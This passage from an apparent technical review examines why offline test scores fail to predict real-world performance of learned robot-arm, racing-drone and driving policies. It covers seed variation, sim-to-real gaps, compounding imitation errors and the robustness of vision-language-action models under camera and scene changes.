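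Miller and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to pick the model with the best test score, provided that a range of models has followed the line under similar shifts. A robot maker could check this by scoring its older and newer models on both the standard test and recordings from a new site.

### Robot arms trained with different seeds

A robot works in a closed loop, so a small difference between two networks can grow in a way it can't when a classifier handles each photograph separately. Some of the best measurements on a real robot come from *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) and an earlier companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026). The robot, an inexpensive arm with two cameras, had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and put it in a basket.

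Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, steering the arm by moving a second, linked arm by hand. Cowling then used imitation learning to train four types of policy on between 12 and 200 of these recordings. The other 25 were the held-out test, which measured how far a policy's movements were from the operator's. Each policy then attempted the task from the same ten starting arrangements of the balls.

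One of the four types was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Cowling trained four copies on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. Their held-out errors differed by about 1%. In ten attempts each on the robot, the copies started moving the arm 2, 3, 6 and 10 times and delivered the ball 1, 3, 4 and 7 times. Once the arm had started, the copies did about equally well.

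The held-out test missed this failure because the recordings typically begin with the operator waiting nearly three seconds before moving, and a policy that stays still matches those opening frames perfectly. The operator always moved eventually, so the recordings never show an arm that has waited too long.

Cowling tested this explanation on another policy, Diffusion Policy. When trained on the original recordings, it failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and retrained it, it failed to start in only 15 of 150, and its success rate rose from 3% to 33%. The held-out scores did not predict this improvement. Cowling didn't retrain SmolVLA on the trimmed recordings, so the pauses are a likely but unproven cause of its failures. The tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings, but brighter light made little difference to how often SmolVLA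 started.

Cowling's results all come from one task on one arm, with only ten attempts per test. When the same copy was tested twice, the number of successes differed by two on average, and two copies have to differ by about six before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The differences in how often SmolVLA started are too large to put down to chance, but the differences in deliveries are borderline. Two copies of Diffusion Policy trained on 100 trimmed demonstrations succeeded in 6 and 0 of ten attempts, and the second scored 0 again when retested. The other two policy types, ACT and π0.5, showed no clear differences between seeds.

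Cowling's data also show both patterns found in image classifiers. Across 20 copies of SmolVLA trained on different numbers of demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed more often (rank correlation −0.68). Among copies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08). The held-out error mostly reflected how many demonstrations a copy was trained on, which Cowling already knew.

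The loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, can also mislead a team choosing among checkpoints from a single training run. For SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, the loss on the held-out recordings was always lowest at the first saved checkpoint. A team that chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have stopped a tenth of the way through training, when the policies' movements were up to 41% further from the operator's than at the end. The loss measures how well these networks repair movements that the training program has deliberately corrupted, whereas the robot uses only the finished movement. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the arm, so nobody knows how the earlier ones would have performed.

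Simulations suggest that changing the training seed only occasionally has a large effect. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 25 pairs of policies that differed only in their training seed. The two policies' prediction errors never differed by more than 2.3% of their average. Their success rates typically differed by about 2% of their average, but in one pair by 25%. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), success rates averaged over twelve simulated tasks had standard deviations of at most 1.7 points across three seeds, and four vision networks ranked in the same order with each seed. Seeds mattered more in *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which changed the scene while a simulated robot was working. The effect of a visual change varied by 3 to 4 points across three seeds, about half the size of the effect.

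To choose between copies, Cowling recommends testing them on the real robot and counting failures to start separately from other failures. Cowling also proposes a stress test that needs no robot. The tester shows each policy the opening frames of the held-out recordings, where the arm is at rest, and checks whether the policy's output would move the arm within a second. It is not yet known whether the result would predict how often the real arm starts.

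## Racing drones trained in simulation

Cowling's robot arms learned from at most 200 recordings of a person doing the task. A policy that learns by trial and error needs far more practice, and on a real robot many of its errors would be crashes. Engineers therefore usually train it in a simulator, where attempts are fast and crashes do no damage. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues gave their racing drone Swift 100 million simulated steps of practice in 50 minutes on one workstation. At a hundred steps per second, a real drone would have to fly for more than eleven days to get the same practice.

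### What the simulator leaves out

Roboticists call the differences between a simulator and the real machine the reality gap. A racing drone's camera blurs the image in fast turns, and its accelerometer can give wrong readings when the frame vibrates. The airflow around the propellers at high speed is hard to calculate. A real drone also has delays, and to match them Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, had to add 33 milliseconds to their simulator for the camera image and 11 for the motor command.

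Training can make the gap worse. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, the simulator returns a numerical reward, and the training program makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The program cannot distinguish a good flying technique from one that works only because the simulator is wrong. Verraest and colleagues found that their policies tended to switch the motors between fully on and fully off. This can be the best way to fly in simulation, where motors never get hot, but it overheats real motors or even burns them out. The team fixed the problem by penalising abrupt changes in the motor commands. This switching resembles the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, but the misleading regularity was in the simulated physics rather than in the pictures.

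### Fitting the simulator to real flights

Swift has a learned perception system and a learned policy. One neural network finds the corners of the square racing gates in the camera image, and the software uses them with a map of the track to work out the drone's position. A separate program tracks the drone's motion from camera images and motion sensors, but at speed, blur makes it lose the features it was following and its estimate drifts badly. Swift uses the gates to correct the drift. The policy then takes the estimated position, speed and orientation, and the location of the next gate, and outputs the total thrust and the rates at which the drone should rotate. Its reward in training came mainly from progress towards the next gate, with extra reward for keeping the gate in view and a penalty for crashing.

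A policy trained only on perfect simulated estimates flew poorly on the real drone, so Kaufmann and colleagues measured what the simulator was getting wrong. They flew three real runs, about 50 seconds in all, in a hall with a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that records a drone's position very precisely. Comparing these records with Swift's own estimates and with the simulator's predictions gave them two corrections:

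estimated state = true state + perception error

real acceleration = simulated acceleration + correction

The perception errors varied from run to run, so the researchers modelled them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can generate any number of new error histories resembling the recorded ones. The errors in acceleration were mostly repeatable, so the simulator looked up the five most similar recorded moments and averaged their corrections. The researchers added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps, so it could practise with roughly the errors it would meet on the track. In Piazzoni and colleagues' terms, the policy trained on W + E instead of W. A second round of recording and retraining changed almost nothing.

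Swift then raced three human champions on a 75-metre track they had practised on for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and its best race was half a second faster than any of theirs. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift's policy received no information about the other drone, so Swift could not avoid that drone or slow down to protect a lead. The collisions with opponents therefore have little to do with the reality gap.

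To see how much the error models contributed, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained without error models, a policy trained with random variations, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track under ideal conditions. When the researchers added realistic perception errors or more accurate aerodynamics, Swift still finished, with slightly slower laps, but none of the others completed a lap.

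The test favoured Swift, because the perception errors came from the same model it had trained with. The researchers acknowledged this and repeated part of the test after giving the other methods the error model too. Those methods all got further round the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

The error models describe one drone on one track in one hall. Kaufmann and colleagues state that Swift's perception system can fail if the surroundings look different from how they did in training. They give changed lighting as an example and note that human pilots cope with it well. They suggest training the gate detector and fitting the perception errors under more varied conditions.

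### Varying the simulator on purpose

Domain randomisation takes a different approach to the reality gap. Engineers vary the simulator so widely that, with luck, the real world looks to the network like one more variation. If ξ stands for one setting of everything the engineers vary, and R(π, ξ) for how well policy π does under that setting, training looks for the policy with the highest average:

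average over ξ of R(π, ξ)

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on simulated images to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern, without trying to make it realistic. They also varied the lights, moved the camera within a box measuring 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, and scattered up to ten other objects on the table. Although the network trained only on these simulated images, it located objects in real webcam images to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using two such networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

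The same experiments showed that the method does not prepare a model for conditions nobody thought to vary. When Tobin and colleagues left the extra objects out of training, the average error on real images with other objects present rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Tests on lone objects would have missed this problem, because the error on those images rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres.

*Deep Drone Racing* (2019) applied the idea to drones. It varied the lighting, the viewpoint, the background and the gates' appearance in simulation, and the resulting policy flew real tracks about as well as one trained on real images.

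Randomisation can also make a drone slower, because a policy that has to do well on average with both strong and weak motors cannot take corners at speeds that only strong motors can handle. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this with a small racing drone on a figure-eight track. They estimated its physical properties, such as thrust and drag, from flight data, then trained networks with those values varied by different amounts. Motion capture supplied the drone's position, so vision errors did not affect the results. The table shows how many gates the drone passed in 12 seconds, over three real flights per network and matching simulated ones.

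| Variation in training | Gates in simulation | Gates in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| Wide enough to cover two different drones | 42 | 31 |

The network trained without variation performed superbly in simulation but was useless on the real drone. A little variation gave the best real flights, and more made the drone slower, though chance differences between training runs could partly explain the small differences between 10%, 20% and 30%. Variation helped only within the range it covered. In simulation, networks trained for this drone, including those trained with 30% variation, crashed in at least 99.8% of runs when they controlled a larger drone with about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio.

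These flights seem to contradict Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, in which the randomised policy failed. The results probably differ because they depend heavily on which ranges the engineers choose. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice of first calibrating the simulator against the real system so that the variations cover what the robot will meet. Ferede and colleagues did this with their flight data. Domain randomisation therefore often needs real measurements too, though they can be much rougher than those used for Swift's error models.

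### Racing without motion capture

That difference mattered in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, when the organisers of a drone race banned motion capture and allowed each drone one forward-facing camera. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report that their drone reached 28 metres per second and flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds. The drone also knocked out three human world champions in head-to-head races. No human pilot recorded a time below 19 seconds in those races. The official results give no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for either drone in the final, so crashes probably decided much of the contest.

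The Delft drone finds gates with a neural network trained on about seven synthetic images for every real one, with added blur, noise and colour changes. A second, very small network turns the estimated position and speed directly into motor commands. The team trained most versions of this network with physical properties varied by 40% or more. Guido de Croon, one of the designers, said in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that this training simulated only the physics, not the camera.

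The simulator predicted completion times closely but was much less accurate about crashes. In simulation, every version of the control network finished about 90% of its runs. On the real track, the most cautious version finished 88% of its 43 flights, but the version that won the time trial finished only 5 of 7. Bahnam and colleagues say the simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model the vision errors that sometimes caused real crashes.

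Sensor faults also caused crashes. The accelerometer could measure up to 16 times the force of gravity, and hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit. Its readings then became so wrong that the drone lost track of its position, which caused both of the winning version's crashes. The team added a check that compares each reading with the acceleration a physical model predicts and uses the prediction when the two differ too much. The winning version finished 2 of 4 flights without the check and all 3 flights with it.

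Because a camera cable was badly placed, electrical interference also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone still completed the course with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected implausible gate positions and relied on its motion estimate until a good image arrived. In the worst flight it covered more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed one gate and hit the next. As with the missed pedestrians in the first section, the length of the gap between usable images mattered as well as the number of corrupted ones.

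### Flying from images and learned simulators

Verraest and colleagues, at the same laboratory, replaced the separate position estimate and controller with one policy called SkyDreamer. A first network marks which pixels in the camera image belong to a gate. SkyDreamer uses this black-and-white mask instead of the raw image, along with readings of rotation and motor speed, to produce motor commands. Three of the four earlier image-based racing policies they compared it with had flown real drones using computer-generated images, so those flights tested the policies under real physics but not with real camera images.

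SkyDreamer learns partly inside a neural network, called a world model, that acts as a simulator. The world model trains on flights in an ordinary simulator and learns to predict what will happen next. The policy then practises on these predictions, 0.18 seconds at a time. The world model also outputs an estimate of the drone's position, which engineers can check after a crash. Most end-to-end policies don't provide such an estimate.

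Simulated gate masks were too clean, so the researchers trained another network to make them as ragged as real ones. The drone then completed all 75 laps on three small courses, but that count excludes a flight they aborted because the software failed to register a gate the drone had passed. They also had to cover part of the room that the gate-finding network consistently mistook for a gate. Five of six flights succeeded on a larger course, at speeds of up to 21 metres per second. The other flight used a second drone and ended in a crash, probably, the researchers think, because its camera was mounted at an angle outside the range used in training.

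SkyDreamer can cope with some conditions outside its training range. In another flight, a failing battery cut the motors' top speed by about 30%, to well below anything SkyDreamer had trained with. The system detected the loss, changed its path and finished all five laps. The outcomes may have differed because SkyDreamer could measure its motor speeds directly but had to infer the camera angle from images.

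A simulator can also copy the appearance of a particular place. *Crazyflow* (2026) describes a small drone that learned to steer towards goals using images from a 3D reconstruction of its flight space. Building the reconstruction and training the policy took less than an hour and a half. The real drone, with its computing done on a workstation, then reached ten goals in a row. A reconstruction like this records one room under one set of lights, so a change to either could reopen the gap between simulated and real images.

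Lighting was still a problem when the Abu Dhabi championship returned in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the human pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the local Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, after the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. The institute's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026). Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, told Dajani that lighting absent from training can affect the camera, and that disturbances from a nearby drone can upset the sensors until the drone loses control. The team does train with disturbances. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, two clipped gates almost immediately, one spiralled off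 course and only one finished.

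## Driving networks trained to copy human drivers

Most driving networks start with imitation learning from recordings of people driving, which developers can collect in bulk. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses only these recordings.

Engineers can test these networks in two ways. Open-loop evaluation compares the network's output with recorded human driving, so a mistake never affects what the network sees next. Closed-loop evaluation lets the network drive, usually in a simulator. Networks that do very well in open-loop tests often drive badly.

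### How small errors grow

A small steering error can give the network a view that the human driver never recorded. The recordings contain few examples of steering back on course, so errors tend to compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the network's average error rate in situations the expert reached. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then

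expected cost ≤ expert's cost + εT²

If errors had no effect on later inputs, the network would spend only εT extra steps in error on average. For a network that errs once in 1,000 decisions (ε = 0.001) and drives for a minute at ten decisions a second (T = 600), that is 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 steps. With compounding, the bound allows up to 0.001 × 600² = 360 steps, more than half the drive.

The worst case is when the errors come at the start. A network with a 60% chance of erring on the first step, and no chance on the other 599, also averages one error per 1,000 steps. If it never recovers, it spends 0.6 × 600 = 360 steps in error on average. If the errors were spread evenly and it still never recovered, it would spend about 150.

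The ability to recover therefore matters a great deal. Ross and colleagues proved a milder bound of uεT on the extra cost, where ε is the error rate in situations the network reaches by itself and u is the most that one error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover within ten steps, the extra cost of the one-minute drive would be at most 6 steps.

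Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested a recent driving network called garage inside junctions. When they placed it at recorded positions, its plan for two seconds ahead went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when it drove by itself. On straight roads, most of the networks they tested steered back after drifting, so small errors do not always grow.

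### When the last action predicts the next

A network trained to copy a driver can also do well in training by repeating the driver's last action, because a driver's actions change slowly. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts every decision but one. A car following that rule would never leave the light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use a similar example to explain what they call the copycat problem.

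A network can often infer the driver's last action without being given it, for instance by comparing two successive images. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the recordings by braking only when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. This error, in which the network treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

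The dashboard was only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations but gave some of them the previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks that received it needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they were better at predicting expert moves held out from training but played worse.

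De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results from driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent positions. That network had the lower prediction error on held-out driving (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99) but drove worse. Its distance score was 145 against 269, it needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and it had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

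Wen and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities and gave each policy two successive observations, from which it could infer them. They measured how accurately a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. The prediction error was about a fifth of the expert's for a walking robot and about a fortieth for a humanoid, so the policies repeated themselves far more than the experts they learned from. The walker scored 592 against the expert's 2,428, and fell because one knee stayed extended when it should have bent. The second observation helped in five of the six tasks because it was the only source of information about velocity, but most policies still performed far below the expert.

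The shortcut can leave a car stuck. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". In the training recordings, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the networks associated zero speed with staying off the throttle. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. The same problem may explain why Cowling's robot arms, which learned from recordings that began with a pause, failed to start.

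The demonstrations came from a program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian, so careless human driving did not cause the failures. The test had 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, and any substantial collision ended a run in failure. Codevilla and colleagues counted an inertia failure when the car had stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of runs lost to inertia rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Two copies trained with different random seeds also failed differently, with one hitting other vehicles more often and the other stopping too much.

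### High scores on recordings and failed turns

Developers now compare end-to-end driving networks mainly on NAVSIM, a set of tests built from recorded drives. The network is given a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. The test checks whether the plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. These checks are more informative than measuring the plan's distance from the human driver's path, but the network is never given the view that would result from its own plan. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first end-to-end network to beat the recorded human driver's score on the original version of NAVSIM.

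Gao and colleagues tested six released networks on 269 turns in three closed-loop simulators, which rebuild real streets from recorded drives. The table shows the share of turns that each of the four networks with directly comparable NAVSIM scores completed.

| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
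| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Between 86% and 95% of these networks' plans for the turns in NAVSIM passed a stricter test. In closed-loop driving, the network with the lowest NAVSIM score was the most consistent. Traffic was rarely the problem, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten failed turns.

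To find out what went wrong, Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, angle or speed. Most networks completed some turns from one start and failed them from another, even though the approaches to the junction looked alike. The researchers then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to turns that three of the networks normally completed. This caused failures in 18% to 32% of the turns, depending on the network, but only when the car was rotated towards one particular side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways almost never mattered.

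The researchers also corrected the plans in 71 failed turns by rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns. With rotations of the same size in random directions, it completed only 3. The networks had evidently either detected too little of the error or responded to it too weakly, but the experiments do not show which.

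Other differences contribute to the gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scoring can penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the human chose a different one. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a plan can also stay close to the recorded positions but require abrupt changes in speed or direction. The paper's method smooths the path without retraining the network, and it won a closed-loop driving competition on HUGSIM.

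Some open-loop scores still predict closed-loop driving better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test that runs in CARLA. Across seven networks, distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with the driving score. Across eight networks, open-loop NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive scores. That correlation is strong, but the sample is very small, and the two tests ranked some networks differently. SafeDrive, for example, scored higher than Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM (91.6 to 88.6) but lower on Bench2Drive (66.8 to 73.9).

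Closed-loop tests also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaced a network's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames, which hid the compounding errors the test was supposed to reveal. On a ten-route subset, removing this override cut the score of UniAD, a well-known driving network, from 53.4 to 19.8, but hardly changed the score of another network, VAD. A program that ignored the cameras and followed the route at 5 metres per second scored 48.6 under the standard rules. Bench2Drive's comfort score also mostly measured how long a car stood still, so the networks that got stuck most often got the best comfort scores.

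### Remedies and their costs

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to limit compounding errors. The network first learns from an expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the network on the combined set and repeat. With enough rounds and data, and an expert who can recover quickly from the network's errors, at least one of the resulting policies accumulates extra error relative to the expert that grows roughly with the number of driving steps, T, instead of T². DAgger also weakens the copied-action shortcut. If the car is still waiting at a green light, the expert labels the situation "go", whatever the car did a moment earlier.

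DAgger's main drawback is the amount of expert time it needs. In Wen and colleagues' walking task, it scored 701 after 100 requests to the expert and 2,170 after 1,000, close to the expert's own 2,428. On the humanoid task, it scored only 812 after 500,000 requests, compared with the expert's 4,963. On a real road, DAgger would also require letting a half-trained network drive into trouble, which de Haan and colleagues note may not be possible.

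Engineers can instead deliberately push the car off its path and train the network on the recovery. Codevilla and colleagues did this by adding noise to their demonstrator's controls. Engineers then don't have to wait for the network to make mistakes, but they have to guess which mistakes it will make. Gao and colleagues pushed a simulated car off course at junctions and trained a network on the recoveries. The network handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a network given equally long extra training without them. It was no better at ordinary turns in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM it completed 17 percentage points fewer. It had come to rely too much on the navigation route, which can lie metres outside the lane at corners.

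Hiding past observations prevents a network from copying the previous action, but it also discards useful information, such as how fast the car ahead is moving. Wen and colleagues' walker scored 363 with one observation and 592 with two. They raised the score to 1,296 by training the policy against a second network, which was trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. This removed information about the previous action except where it also helped to predict the next one. The method did not significantly improve results when the inputs were images.

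Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained their network to predict speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, its success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to direct a network's attention to relevant parts of the scene, so it needs gaze data as well as recorded actions.

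In closed-loop training, a network drives in a simulator and learns from the situations its own driving creates. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes two such simulators for openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. One shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, and the other is a learned world model that generates images. Policies trained this way have steered real cars in a driver-assistance product, but the work did not cover learned speed control.

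Gao and colleagues took openpilot's lane-keeping network, which its developers had not designed for turns at junctions, and retrained 5% of its adjustable values. In the AlpaSim simulator, it completed 19% of turns before retraining, 51% after training on recordings, and 76% after a version of DAgger in which software supplied the labels. It also improved in the two simulators it had not trained in, reaching 56% on Odyssey and 47% on HUGSIM. Without the examples from its own driving, its completion rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower in each simulator. Collecting the closed-loop data took about 28 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with about one hour for the final training.

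*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a similar approach, which raised an already strong network's driving score on Bench2Drive by 5.3 points. Practice in a simulator can also overfit a network to that simulator. Gao and colleagues tested networks in three simulators, and for five of the networks, the developers had already used one of the three for training or reported results on it. These five networks completed an average of 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two.

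### Whether more data closes the gap

Codevilla and colleagues' extra data came from one small simulated town, so it added little variety. Companies have since trained networks on far more data from real driving. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained networks at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The networks turned camera images directly into a planned path. Their error on held-out recordings kept falling as the data grew, though slowly by the end. The researchers estimated that another 5% improvement would take about 273,000 more hours.

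The networks drove in closed loop on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre. A larger planning network did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo got a more encouraging result with about 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the size of the network, the data and the computing power together, closed-loop failures fell roughly as a power law, with each doubling of computing power removing a similar fraction of the remaining avoidable failures. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores because those studies compared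 networks of different designs.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA's networks also shared one basic design and still reached a plateau. The tests differed in other ways. Waymo's networks received a description of the roads, traffic lights and surrounding vehicles from a perception system, so they did not have to interpret unfamiliar camera images. Their runs lasted 30 seconds, which left less time for errors to build up than a long motorway drive would. Waymo also had more than 50 times as much data as NVIDIA. Neither study measured failures on real roads.

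The Waymo results suggest that copying people has not yet reached its limit, but the failed turns of 2026 show that the gap remains for many released networks. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau in their results partly to situations missing from the training data. More hours of competent human driving would add few of these situations, because competent drivers seldom need to recover from the mistakes a network makes.

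## Robot arms that fail when the camera or the scene changes

More data helps only if it includes the situations a network will encounter. Developers of robot arms have tried to get more varied data by pooling recordings from many laboratories, and have trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) on them. Cowling's SmolVLA was a small model of this kind. The larger models complete nearly every task in the standard simulated test, but many fail when someone moves the camera, and some carry out a familiar task instead of the one in the instruction.

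### Training and scoring a VLA

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web. Developers then train it on robot recordings, which pair camera images and a written instruction with the arm's movements. A common source of these recordings is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million that many research groups made separately on different robots. Finally, developers fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller number of demonstrations of the tasks they want it to do.

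A movement command is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, produces these numbers much as a language model produces words. It divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and gives each interval its own symbol in the model's vocabulary, replacing 256 symbols that the language model rarely used. π0, another widely used VLA, has a separate, smaller network for movement, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several steps until they form a short sequence of commands.

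Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tasks come in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations of each task for training. In a typical evaluation, a VLA attempts each task 50 times. Its score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the four groups, with no partial credit for near-successes.

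Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six recent policies through LIBERO three times each. The policies' average scores all fell between 96.5% and 98.1%, so it is hard to tell from them which policies are better.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept LIBERO's 40 tasks but varied one kind of condition at a time. They moved the external camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instructions, or altered the lighting. In other tests they replaced the textures of the walls and table, degraded the images with blur or fog, or changed the layout by adding objects or shifting the target.

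The table shows the success rates of π0 and of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the arm's wrist. The last column is for a copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained without the wrist camera.

| What changed | Average of ten policies | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Outside camera | 28.5% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
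| Arm's starting pose | 30.5% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Image quality | 50.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Instruction wording | 65.3% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Background | 67.5% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

The camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing far around the scene, but some changes only turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. The wrist camera stayed as it was, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT did so much better with it.

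The figures for π0 should be read with some caution. *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a newer policy, lists a rerun of π0 that scored 61.0% under camera changes and 40.8% under new starting poses. Wang and colleagues warn that scores on the same benchmark can differ because of the saved copy of the model, the wording of the prompt or the rule for ending an attempt. Even in the rerun, π0 lost 30 points when the camera changed and 50 when the starting pose did.

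Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each pair. Suppose one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 50%. If the changes did not interact, the two together would leave 40%. The measured success rates were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts, so tests of single changes will tend to overestimate how well a policy will work in a new room, where the camera, the light and the table may all differ at once.

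### What the policies rely on

A policy that still works against a new background might be responding to the right object, or it might be reaching for the place where the object always was in training. Fei and colleagues ran further tests to find out which.

Replacing every camera image with a black frame cut success almost to zero, so the policies were not just replaying memorised movements. With only the outside camera blacked out, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The close-up view from the wrist changes less with the lighting than the outside view. This fits the results for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate fell 11 points under new lighting with its wrist camera and 27 without it.

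When the researchers separated the two kinds of layout change, they found that extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the policies, including π0. Moving the target object reduced performance much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was rather than what it looked like. That is plausible, but the robot also has to reach for and grasp a moved object differently, so a policy could recognise the object and still fail to pick it up.

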